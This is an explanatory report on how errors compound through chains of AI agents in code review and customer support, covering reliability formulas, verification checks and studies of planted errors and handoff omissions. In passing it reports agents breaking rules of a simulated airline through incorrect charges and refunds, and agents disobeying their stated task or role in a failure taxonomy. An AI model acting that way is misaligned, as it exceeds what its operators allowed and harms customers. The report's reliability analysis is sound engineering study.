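# How Errors Accumulate in Unchecked AI Agent Chains: Code Review and Customer Support

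## What an agent chain is and what makes it unchecked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions, such as writing a message or calling a tool. A tool is any software the model can operate, such as a database search or a refund function. An agent chain is a series of agents in which each one's output becomes the next one's input. Companies build these chains for work that used to pass between employees, such as code that one developer wrote and another reviewed, or support tickets that one employee sorted and another resolved.

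In a chain, an agent can do its own part properly but base it on an earlier agent's mistake. The mistake can then survive several stages and end up in a customer's account or a company's software, even though every request along the way was marked successful.

### The parts of a chain

There is no settled definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes the support agents of the bank Nubank, uses the word more narrowly. It defines an agent as a model that alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it finishes, fails or needs the user, whereas in a workflow the developer fixes the steps in advance. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM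 Workloads* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 services, treats agency as a matter of degree. These differences matter less for chains, because a typical chain combines a workflow with agents. A developer fixes the order of the stages, and a model decides what to do within each stage.

A stage is one agent's part of the work. A step is a single action, such as one model call or one tool call, so a stage in which an agent looks up an order, retrieves the returns policy and writes a note takes at least three steps. A handoff passes work, with any accompanying text or data, to the next stage or to a human. The receiving agent has only what came with the handoff and what it looks up for itself.

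A run is one case's passage through the whole chain, from first input to final outcome. The ordered sequence of steps in a run is its trajectory. A trace is the stored record of a trajectory, and exists only if somebody kept it. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026), which tests agents that answer questions from company data, keeps fairly full traces, with the question, the tool calls, the text and output of each query, errors, retries, timings and the final answer. Other systems can have a record of every stage but none of the run as a whole. In the IT-operations system of *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), for example, each agent writes its own log, and anyone who wants to follow a request from agent to agent has to join the logs first.

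### From a code change to a merge

Most software teams review code by pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the shared codebase. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which agents could handle a pull request from drafting to decision. No company runs the framework as described, though vendors already sell several of its parts separately. A simplified chain that starts with an authoring agent looks like this.

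The authoring agent receives the existing code and an issue, which is a written request to fix a bug or add a feature. It passes on a diff, the list of lines added and removed. A second agent uses the diff to write the pull request's title and description, and links the pull request to the issue it is supposed to resolve. In the design of Kamalı and colleagues, a linking agent searches for that issue with terms from the diff, the commit messages, the branch name and the description another agent just generated. If no existing issue scores above a threshold, the linking agent writes a new one.

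The next stage receives the change and its description, and assigns a reviewer based on expertise, past reviews, current workload and familiarity with the code. The reviewing agent then receives the diff, the description and the linked issue, and passes on comments and a recommendation. Finally, a person or a program receives the recommendation and any test results, and either merges the change into the codebase or returns it to its author.

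In the framework from Kamalı and colleagues, the code's author must confirm the generated description and links before submitting anything, and a human reviewer approves or asks for revisions. The paper's reasons for these human checks include accumulated errors and model hallucinations (confident statements without basis). Without the checks, the same design becomes a chain in which agents read only what other agents wrote. This is a realistic prospect now that AI agents review AI-written code at scale. The framework also stores a summary of each finished review, so a mistake in one run could become background knowledge for the next.

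### From a ticket to a closed case

Suppose a bank's customer writes that a new card has not arrived. The intake agent receives the message and the customer's identity, and passes on a category ("card delivery"), a priority and usually a short summary. The policy agent receives the category, retrieves the rules for it, and passes on a procedure or a list of permitted actions. Gupta and colleagues call such procedures routines. Nubank derives them from the manuals it wrote for human staff. An example routine for card delivery is to greet the customer, retrieve the logistics data, ask questions that depend on the type of address, and then offer a new card if the problem remains unresolved.

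The action agent receives the customer's identity and the permitted action, calls the bank's system to reissue the card, and passes on whatever the system returned. The reply agent receives this result and the conversation so far, and writes to the customer. The closing stage receives the reply and the ticket's status, then marks the case as resolved or escalates it to a human or a more capable agent.

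Nubank uses a single agent with a small set of tools instead of splitting the work this way. The agent handles the conversation and turns to human staff when its confidence is low, and Gupta and colleagues insist that the human should then receive the full context. They also advise against letting the model decide the order of dependent lookups. When a task needs both the carrier's tracking status and the bank's own order record, they wrap the two queries into a single tool, because a model may call them in the wrong order or drop an intermediate result. Dividing the same job among five agents adds four handoffs, and information can be lost at each one. The category is the item most at risk. If the intake agent files the missing card under "lost card", the policy agent can retrieve the correct rules for a lost card, and every later step may look normal.

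### Three meanings of "checked"

A company can say truthfully that it checks every output in its chain and still mean one of three quite different things.

"Checked" may mean that the output is well formed: the data has the expected fields, the code parses, the tool call names a tool that exists. Well-formed output can still be wrong, as Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. They tested language models from 2025 and earlier as support agents at a simulated online retailer of computer parts. Asked for high-priority tickets, GPT-4o put the word "high" into the field for a ticket's status, although the tool had a separate field for priority. Two other models put a product's name where its identification number belonged. These calls would pass a check against a schema (the formal description of what a tool accepts) that requires only text in those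 fields.

The company may instead mean that the output agrees with the stage's input. The checker, which may be a program, a person or another model, compares the output with the material the agent worked from and looks for contradictions. In one case that Ritchie and colleagues report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly retrieved normal-priority tickets but described some of them as high priority in its answer. Comparing the answer with the retrieved tickets would have exposed the error.

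Or the company may mean that the output agrees with the original source or with the real state of the system. The same simulated shop supplies the case that separates this from agreement with input. A customer asked about graphics cards by the maker Vortex Labs. Three models searched for that name, but the catalogue spelled it "VortexLabs", and the search came back empty. The models reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Their answer was well formed, and it agreed perfectly with the search result they had in front of them. It was also false, since the cards were in the catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched again by product name, which amounts to going back to the source. (These are hand-picked illustrations from models that have since had successors, so they clarify the distinction and say little about how often current models fail.)

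Nubank's design rules include all three kinds of check. Typed input schemas check form. Grounding rules require the agent to base what it tells the customer on the data its tools returned. Another rule allows the agent to confirm an outcome only after the system has reported explicit success. This is close to a check on the real state, but a success message from the card system is less direct evidence than opening the account and finding the new card there.

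In this report, a chain is unchecked when no handoff in it is verified against the original source or the real state of the system, even if each output is checked for form and for agreement with its input. This definition is strict, and may seem unfair to engineers who have built schemas and consistency tests, but an agent that faithfully follows a wrong input also produces output that agrees with it. In the example of the missing card, the policy, the action and the reply can each match what came before them even though nobody lost a card. A check that compares neighbouring stages can find only disagreements between them, so it misses any error they share.

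A check can also appear to compare work with the source when it doesn't. Kamalı and colleagues include an agent that compares each pull request with its linked issue and reports whether the change does what was requested, leaves part of it out, or mixes in unrelated work. If a user or project manager wrote the issue, this is a comparison with the source. If the linking agent wrote the issue from the diff and its description, the comparison is circular, because the agent derived the request from the change it is supposed to test. In their framework, a human author stands between these steps and can notice the problem. Another of their agents runs the code in an isolated environment and records what it does. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's description, but it can't show what the requester wanted.

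Real chains will often have one verified handoff followed by three unverified ones. Strictly speaking, such a chain is no longer unchecked, but an error that starts after the verified handoff is no more likely to be caught than in a chain with no verification.

### How companies run agents in production

The most detailed evidence on how common long unattended chains are comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). They interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and received 306 valid responses to an online survey run from late July to late October. Their main results concern the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot phase.

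The best-known figure is that 68% of deployed agents run at most 10 steps before a human intervenes; 47% run at most four. Both percentages are based on the 60 deployed systems for which someone answered the question, so the 68% is about 41 systems, not two thirds of 306. Pan and colleagues asked how many "steps or cycles" can execute before the system requires user input. One cycle may contain several model and tool calls, so some respondents may have counted cycles while others counted calls.

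Even at face value, ten steps is enough for a whole chain. Five support stages of two steps each fit within the limit, and the first human to see the case might be the customer reading the reply. Human intervention also does not amount to verification, since a user who answers a clarifying question gives input without comparing anything with the account.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. An insurance system, for example, always goes from coverage lookup to a review of medical necessity and then to identifying risks, and the agent is free only within each step. Some pipelines had more than 20 subtasks. Humans usually verified the final output, and of the 31 deployed systems with data on evaluation, 74% relied on human judgement. Pan and colleagues found that coding agents are unusual in having compilers and test suites to verify their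 work quickly. Most other agents have no comparable check, so an insurance agent's mistake may surface only later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. Only 8% of the surveyed systems mainly served other software or other agents, but this figure describes the users of whole systems and doesn't show how many agents hand work to each other inside one.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through agent-related events, a course and their professional networks. They ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence about practice, not as fixed rates. The version they published at a machine learning conference in 2026 uses the same 2025 data, and nobody appears to have repeated the survey since.

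The closest successor is *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a much smaller study that graded twelve companies by the most advanced practice they had in production. Seven were at Level 1 and four at Level 2, where agents did bounded tasks such as code review and log analysis, and people, tests or other guardrails checked the results before anything went further. Only one company, at Level 3, ran multi-agent pipelines. Errors there could still propagate through longer interactions, and humans had to judge whether the outputs made sense. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, which draws on more than 500 technical leaders, reports that organisations are moving from single-step automation to multi-stage workflows that span teams. Anthropic sells the models for such workflows, and a move towards them is compatible with few companies running them yet.

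Usage data avoids the problem of self-report. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, Anthropic estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The share with human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where more can go wrong. But Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications, and the company cannot reliably join separate requests from its customers into sessions. An irreversible email at the end of a five-stage chain therefore counts as one call, with no record of the four stages before it.

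## How errors add up from stage to stage

The simplest way to estimate a chain's reliability is to multiply the reliabilities of its stages. If each of n stages is correct with probability p, the whole run is correct with probability p^n. If every stage of the five-stage support chain is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time (0.95^5), so nearly one ticket in four goes wrong. A chain of ten such stages would be right about 60% of the time. For the five-stage chain to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time.

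The calculation assumes that errors at different stages are independent, that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake, and that every mistake ruins the outcome. The last two assumptions make the estimate too pessimistic. A wrong priority label may delay a ticket without changing the answer, and an agent that looks something up may overwrite an earlier agent's error without noticing it. If errors are not independent, the true figure can be higher or lower than the estimate.

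### Adding a check to the formula

A boundary check examines a stage's output before the next stage uses it. Suppose each stage errs with probability e, and a boundary check after it catches a share c of those errors, which are then repaired. The share that gets through, 1 − c, is the check's escape probability. Each stage then leaves an error behind with probability e(1 − c), and a run of n stages is correct with probability (1 − e(1 − c))^n. With e at 5% and c at 0.75, each stage leaves an error in 1.25% of cases, and a five-stage chain is correct about 94% of the time, up from 77% without the checks.

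This version also assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that every repair is correct. It gives the same 94% wherever the checking happens, so a single check at the end would do as well if it could find and repair each error with the same 75% chance. An argument for checking early therefore needs something the formula leaves out. Errors might become harder to find as they move down the chain, or an agent might act on them before the final check, for example by reissuing a card the customer hadn't lost.

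### When one mistake causes others

A seed error is the first mistake in a run that leads to later mistakes. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use an invented manufacturer to show how such an error spreads. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. The procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices. The planning agent moves workers away from other products and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states.

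The formula p^n can still give the correct failure rate for such runs, since a single error is enough to make a run fail. But it does not measure the damage, which in this example grows at every stage.

Some researchers measure how much an error grows or shrinks as it passes from agent to agent. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) scores each agent's output in a sequential chain for false content and computes an amplification factor for the whole chain. A factor above one means the error grew, near one means it persisted, and below one means it shrank.

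In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict this growth from the behaviour of single agents. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and compare what each agent received and produced in the two runs. They use many such pairs to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change in its input. For a simple chain and a single kind of error, their model multiplies these strengths. If three agents pass on an error at 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9 times its size, it ends up at 0.54 times its original size, even though the middle agent made it worse. The full model tracks four kinds of error (factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance). It uses matrices instead of single numbers because a change in one kind can predict a change in another.

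The approach predicted the measured effects fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 across three Qwen models and six ways of arranging agents, including a sequential chain. A regression that skipped the agent-by-agent composition reached 0.47. The tasks were question answering with planted errors, and the measured effect was how much the answer changed, not how often the system failed. Still, the experiments give good reason to drop the assumption that errors never shrink, since an agent may revise or reject a wrong input instead of adopting it.

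*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports worse results from a harsher test, in which researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In chained workflows, this share rose in steps as messages moved along the chain. In five of the six frameworks tested, every agent eventually adopted the error, including in settings where one agent was a reviewer or quality tester. An agent has more reason to believe its instructions than a note from another agent, so ordinary mistakes may spread less easily. Still, the result suggests that naming one agent "reviewer" is not enough to provide a check.

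### When agents fail on the same cases

Errors can also occur together without one causing the other, because some cases are hard for every agent. For example, a rambling ticket that mentions two cards and an old complaint may mislead the intake, policy and reply agents.

Correlated errors of this kind raise the chain's average accuracy. If all five stages fail on the same 5% of tickets, the chain is right 95% of the time, but if each stage fails on a different 5%, it is right only 75% of the time. When we know only that each stage is right 95% of the time, the chain's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 95% (the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds). The 77% from p^n is close to the bottom of that range.

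Correlation does harm by weakening the checks. The value of 0.75 for c presumably comes from a test on errors in general. If the checking agent runs on the same model as the agent it checks, it has to catch the errors that this model tends to make, which may be the ones it is least able to detect.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how strongly agents' failures are linked. They preregistered their hypotheses, ran 18,000 tasks through a handoff between two agents, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of a language model. When both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one failed. The odds of one agent failing were several hundred times higher when the other had failed. Replacing one of the two with a different model lowered the association significantly. Choosing that model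 from another vendor did not lower it further, although they had predicted it would.

The 90% figure warrants caution because it comes from one fairly small model and from independent researchers whose result other groups have yet to reproduce. It also depends on how often each agent fails, as Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves warn about statistics of this type. In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad work, without sharing the first agent's blind spots. But bad work can't be the whole explanation, or changing the model would have made less difference.

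The effect on the formula's result can be large. If c is 0.75 for errors in general but only 0.10 for errors that the author and the checker share, and all errors are shared, the chain of five comes out right about 79% of the time, hardly better than with no check. These figures are illustrative rather than estimated, since the experiment tested two agents working in sequence and neither agent was asked to find the other's mistakes.

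Adding more agents and letting them vote has the same problem. Three independent agents that each err 5% of the time would produce a wrong majority in at most about 0.7% of cases. But *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that a shared failure makes all three fail at once. The program that counts the votes can fail too, and adding agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below that program's.

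Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence that the components fail independently after accounting for the conditions they share. They cite the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in support, so they are endorsing that result, not measuring it again. More important for designing a chain, they also warn that a stage that adds no new information only reprocesses evidence the chain already had. By this standard, a reviewer adds information if it has the source document or a test result, but not if it has only the previous agent's text.

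### The Hallucination Snowball

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain with this weakness and tracked planted errors through it. Its four agents answer questions about company finances. The Researcher extracts figures from official filings. The Analyst computes changes and ratios from the Researcher's output alone. The Writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency without access to any source.

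Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with known answers. Right after the Researcher's stage, a script altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

They describe how such an error changes form. Suppose the Researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the filing gives $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. The Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the well-structured analysis. The report now contains a false figure, a false trend and an explanation for a rise that didn't happen.

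#### How well the errors could be found

In their first experiment, with GPT-4o mini in all four roles, Singh and Pawar tried to find the planted errors in the output of every stage using two methods. They used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, in the role of a forensic auditor with no access to the correct figures. They also used a simple program that compared each number with the known answer, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's original output.

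| Output of | GPT-4o judge | Source-matching program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's rate fell by 21.1 points over the chain, and more than half of that drop came at the first handoff, where raw figures were turned into calculations. The rate changed little at the Reviewer's stage, because the Reviewer edited the text without transforming it.

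A better judge catches more errors but still misses some. When Singh and Pawar had other models check the Researcher's output, Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0% of the errors and Llama 3 70B only 51.4%. Without the source, a judge can only assess whether a figure is plausible. All four newly tested models were best at catching altered percentages, which often looked absurd. Dollar amounts were harder, since a large company's costs could plausibly have been a fifth higher than they were. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen's rate would fall to 60–65% by the last stage, but they didn't test it at that stage.

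#### Where the checks stood

In the second part of the study, Singh and Pawar tested where to place checks. They rebuilt the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it without checks, with one source-matching check after the Reviewer, and with the same kind of check after each of the first three agents. The checks between agents marked wrong figures and passed the corrections to the next agent.

Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with the final check and 16.2% with the boundary checks. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% without checks to 68.6% with boundary checks.

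The boundary checks caught 75.4% of the errors between Researcher and Analyst, 51.7% between Analyst and Writer, and 10.7% between Writer and Reviewer. The study's best-known figures are the corresponding escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become almost irreversible as they turn into prose, that the timing of a check matters more than having one, and that companies should invest in the first handoff.

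#### What the numbers support

The comparison between 58.4% and 16.2% is less fair than it looks, because Singh and Pawar's final check could only flag errors in the finished report, while the boundary checks could send corrections to the next agent. The experiment changed both the timing of the check and its power to correct, so it can't separate their effects. The small gap between 60.7% and 58.4% doesn't show how useful final checks are either. Since the final check couldn't change the report, that gap can only be chance variation between runs. A company could easily have a final check return a faulty report to the Writer or pass it to a person, but the study didn't test either option.

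The first experiment's results also count against the claim that prose makes errors almost irreversible. At the last stage, the source-matching program still found 67.1% of the planted errors, slightly more than it had found in the Writer's text. For 244 of the 346 errors (70.5%), at least one of the two instruments detected the error at every stage. In most cases, then, a reader who checked the final report against the source could still have found the false figure. The judge's decline supports the narrower conclusion that a reader without the source has more trouble finding errors in a finished report than in a list of figures.

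Even that decline may be partly an artefact, because the rate at every stage is a share of all 346 errors. A false figure that the Writer left out would therefore count as one the instruments missed. This seems to have happened often, judging by the numbers for the second chain.

| Planted errors still present in the output of | No checks | Boundary checks |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
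| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

In the chain without checks, more than a quarter of the errors disappeared at the Writer's stage, most likely because a short report has no room for every figure. The p^n formula rules out this kind of recovery, which happened by accident. The recovery may also be incomplete, since a report can omit the false cost figure but keep the growth rate that the Analyst computed from it.

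The same table changes the meaning of the 89.3%. The catch rates of the boundary checks also appear to be shares of all 346 errors, including those already gone. Only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text when the last boundary check ran, so catching 10.7% of the original total would mean catching more than 40% of what was left. The same rough calculation gives about 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Errors in prose were harder to catch, but the catch rate fell much less than the escape probabilities suggest.

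Singh and Pawar also multiply the three escape probabilities to get a predicted survival rate of 10.6%. This figure applies to a chain with three checks. In an unchecked chain, the measured survival rate is 60.7%, so using 10.6% would understate the rate by a factor of almost six.

Multiplication also works poorly for the chain with checks, because it treats the checks as independent. The first check caught about 261 errors, and all three together caught 266. The second and third checks therefore caught about five of the roughly 85 errors that the first missed, whereas independent checks with the reported rates would have caught nearly fifty. About 23% of the errors escaped every check, more than twice the share that multiplication predicts. The checks are correlated here because all three are copies of the same program and share its blind spots, such as a number written in a different unit.

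No condition had only the first check, so the experiment did not test the advice to check the first handoff on its own. The advice is plausible, since a raw figure is the easiest thing to compare with a source, and an early correction keeps later agents from building on the error. But after the first check had marked its errors, the Analyst's output still contained 70.2% of the planted figures, and the steepest fall came after the second check had marked many of them again. The second check may therefore have caused much of the reduction, even though it found almost no new errors.

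The large difference between no checks and checks with correct reference values and the power to correct errors still stands, because a fall from 60.7% to 16.2% is far too big to be chance. But the checks also left gaps in reports. In 87 of the 266 cases in which a check caught an error, the next agent dropped the false figure but failed to put in the right one. An automatic score for internal consistency was 3.93 out of 5 with boundary checks, 4.16 without checks and 4.44 with the final check. Reports in the no-check and final-check conditions were produced in the same way, so the difference between their scores shows how noisy the measure is. The score also doesn't measure whether a report is true.

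These rates are all for planted errors, so they measure what happens once an error exists, not how often agents make one. The planted errors were large; Singh and Pawar didn't test shifts below 5%, which would be harder to catch. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current models, and newer ones might check more of what they receive. Financial figures are also easier to check than most agent output, because each can be compared with the correct figure in a filing. A code change or a support ticket often has no such reference, and some of the information needed to check it may be lost in the handoff.

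### The same task, run again

The calculations so far treat p as a fixed property of a stage, but an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task later. A team that tests each case only once will not see this variation.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times with each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. On τ-bench, an agent handles simulated customer requests such as refunds and booking changes. GAIA contains 165 research-like tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They give the example of an airline agent that gets the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and refuses it twice. (The example is hypothetical, but this is the behaviour their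 tests look for.)

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures whether an agent can do a task. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, measures whether it does the task reliably. For a task with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a pass@5 of more than 99.9% and a pass^5 of about 33%. The formula p^k has the same form as p^n, but k is the number of times one agent attempts the same task, while n is the number of different stages in one run.

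Average accuracy doesn't show this difference. An agent that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20 has an accuracy, pass@5 and pass^5 of 80%. Another agent, with an 80% chance of solving each task, has the same accuracy, but its pass^5 is 33%. The first agent is much easier to manage because its owner can find the 20 tasks it fails and send them to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this property as outcome consistency. For each task they take the observed success rate r, compute (2r − 1)^2, and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A task that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. They score consistent failure as highly as consistent success to separate consistency from capability.

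The scores were low for all models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in different orders.

They combine consistency with two other properties in an overall reliability score. One is robustness, which covers tool failures, changed data formats and rephrased instructions. The other is predictability, which concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while this overall score improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Some parts did improve clearly: recent models' confidence matches their average success rate better, and they break the rules of the simulated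 airline less often. (Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation there.)

A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one might object that reliability isn't separate from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That seems right for now, but the gap between capability and reliability should close on any benchmark that models come close to solving. The moderate gains on τ-bench may be an early sign of this.

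The evidence has limits. The researchers kept only 26 τ-bench tasks after removing those with faulty answer keys, and they tested each benchmark with only one agent design. The overall score depends on which components they chose and how they weighted them. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested. They tested agents working alone, and they list the spread of errors between agents as a question for future work.

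In a chain, an inconsistent early stage can send identical tickets down different routes. If the intake agent files a missing card under "card delivery" four times out of five and under "lost card" the fifth time, the later agents will follow different policies and may take different actions. A single successful test of the chain shows only that one of these routes works. Repeating the run would often give a correct result, as the high pass@5 suggests, but a company can use that result only if it can tell the correct run from the others.

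## What gets lost when one agent hands work to another

The errors in the previous section began inside one agent and travelled down the chain. A handoff can also create an error, even when the agents on both sides do their work properly. Suppose the bank's customer tells the intake agent that she has moved, but the agent leaves this out of its summary. The action agent then sends the new card to her old address. Nothing in the handoff gave it reason to doubt that address.

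### How many failures happen between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces from five open-source frameworks and noted every kind of failure they saw, without a list prepared in advance. Three annotators then labelled samples independently and revised the definitions until their labels agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces of programming, maths and general research tasks from seven frameworks.

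| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Lost history | An agent falls back to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Missed stopping point | An agent doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
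| Misalignment between agents (32.35%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | No request for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
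| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Work ends before the goal is met | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but gets it wrong | 9.1% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are shares of all the failures o1 labelled. They don't give the chance that a run contains a particular failure.

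The group of failures classed as happening between agents makes up about a third of the total, but it includes some that a single agent can produce. The largest item in the group, a mismatch between reasoning and action, takes place inside one agent, and an agent can also drift from its task on its own. Only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input clearly need a second agent, and together they account for 2.75% of failures. Adding conversation resets and missing requests for clarification brings the share to just under 12%. By this count, an agent working alone could have produced most of the failures in these systems.

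The count probably understates what handoffs lose, though, because an omission leaves no text to label. To find one, the labeller has to work out that one agent had a fact, that another needed it, and that the first never sent it. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information looks much the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its history. In their example of withholding, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. The phone agent didn't tell the supervisor what format a username had to have, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Those failures made the omission easy to notice, but if the next tool call had succeeded with the wrong data, the trace would have looked normal at that point. In a comparison with human experts, the labeller, o1, also missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked, and about one in six of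 its own labels was wrong.

Repeating steps is the most common failure in MAST, but a later comparison suggests that it often does little damage. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to failed and successful runs from three newer models. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs, but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect verification differed much more, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and it showed the largest gap for the other two models as well. Part of this gap is built in, since a run that ends with a wrong answer will often include a check that should have caught it.

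*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also objects that an engineer can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures it is most likely to show. Cemri and colleagues do have evidence that design matters. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, they added a check of programs against the task's overall goal, and the success rate improved by 15.6% with the same underlying model. But they drew their traces from research frameworks running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that age or older, so each failure's share may be quite different in a current production system.

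### Context that the sender leaves out

Researchers can measure an omission only if they know exactly what the sender had and what the receiver needed. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured the omission of one small item. In the benchmark, a language model plays an applied scientist who interviews a simulated business user and then builds an agent for that business. In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrating agent conducts the interviews and delegates the programming to a coding agent. The coding agent starts each assignment with a new conversation, so it knows only what the orchestrator writes in its instructions and what it can see in the workspace files.

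The orchestrator's own system prompt describes how documents will reach the finished agent. Each one arrives with a type, a name, and its content in a field named "file_data". If the code never refers to that field, the finished agent can't read the documents.

Srivastava and colleagues searched the code from 292 builds by seven models for the field name. When it was missing, they checked the orchestrator's messages to see whether it had passed the name on. In 29 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name and never sent it. This loss could occur only in the three of seven tasks that involve attached documents, where the rate was 23% (29 of 126 builds).

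Of the 29 losses, 24 came from compliance review, where the finished agent looks for policy violations in a document, and five came from the other two tasks with attachments. The compliance review specification has no section of its own about the interface, whereas the customer call specification names the field when it explains how to read the transcript. The orchestrators seem to have dropped the detail more often when it appeared only in their general instructions.

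In one compliance-review build, the orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, told the coding agent that the document text was whatever was in the input. The coding agent wrote code that tried three plausible but wrong field names, "content", "data" and "b64". The finished agent never saw the contract it was supposed to review. It still scored 0.37, while a similar build whose coding agent had received the right instruction scored 0.50. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen a mediocre reviewer, with no sign that it couldn't read the contracts.

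Compliance-review builds that lost the field averaged 0.18, and the rest averaged 0.44. This gap overstates the effect of losing the field, because stronger models lost it less often and also do better on the task overall. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it, and with six compliance-review builds each, they account for 12 of the 18 builds that kept it. A fair estimate would compare builds by the same model, as in the Opus 4.8 example, but it would need more than one such pair.

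In 18 attachment builds each, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost the field 4 times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost it 6 times, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost it 7 times and GPT-OSS-120B lost it 8 times. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their vendors' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the interface file also writes the code. All 54 of those builds read their attachments. The vendors' tools differ in other ways, and the Claude tool generally used more tokens, but the absence of failures there suggests that the handoff caused them. A handoff doesn't always cause the loss, since even the weakest model passed the name on in more than half of its builds.

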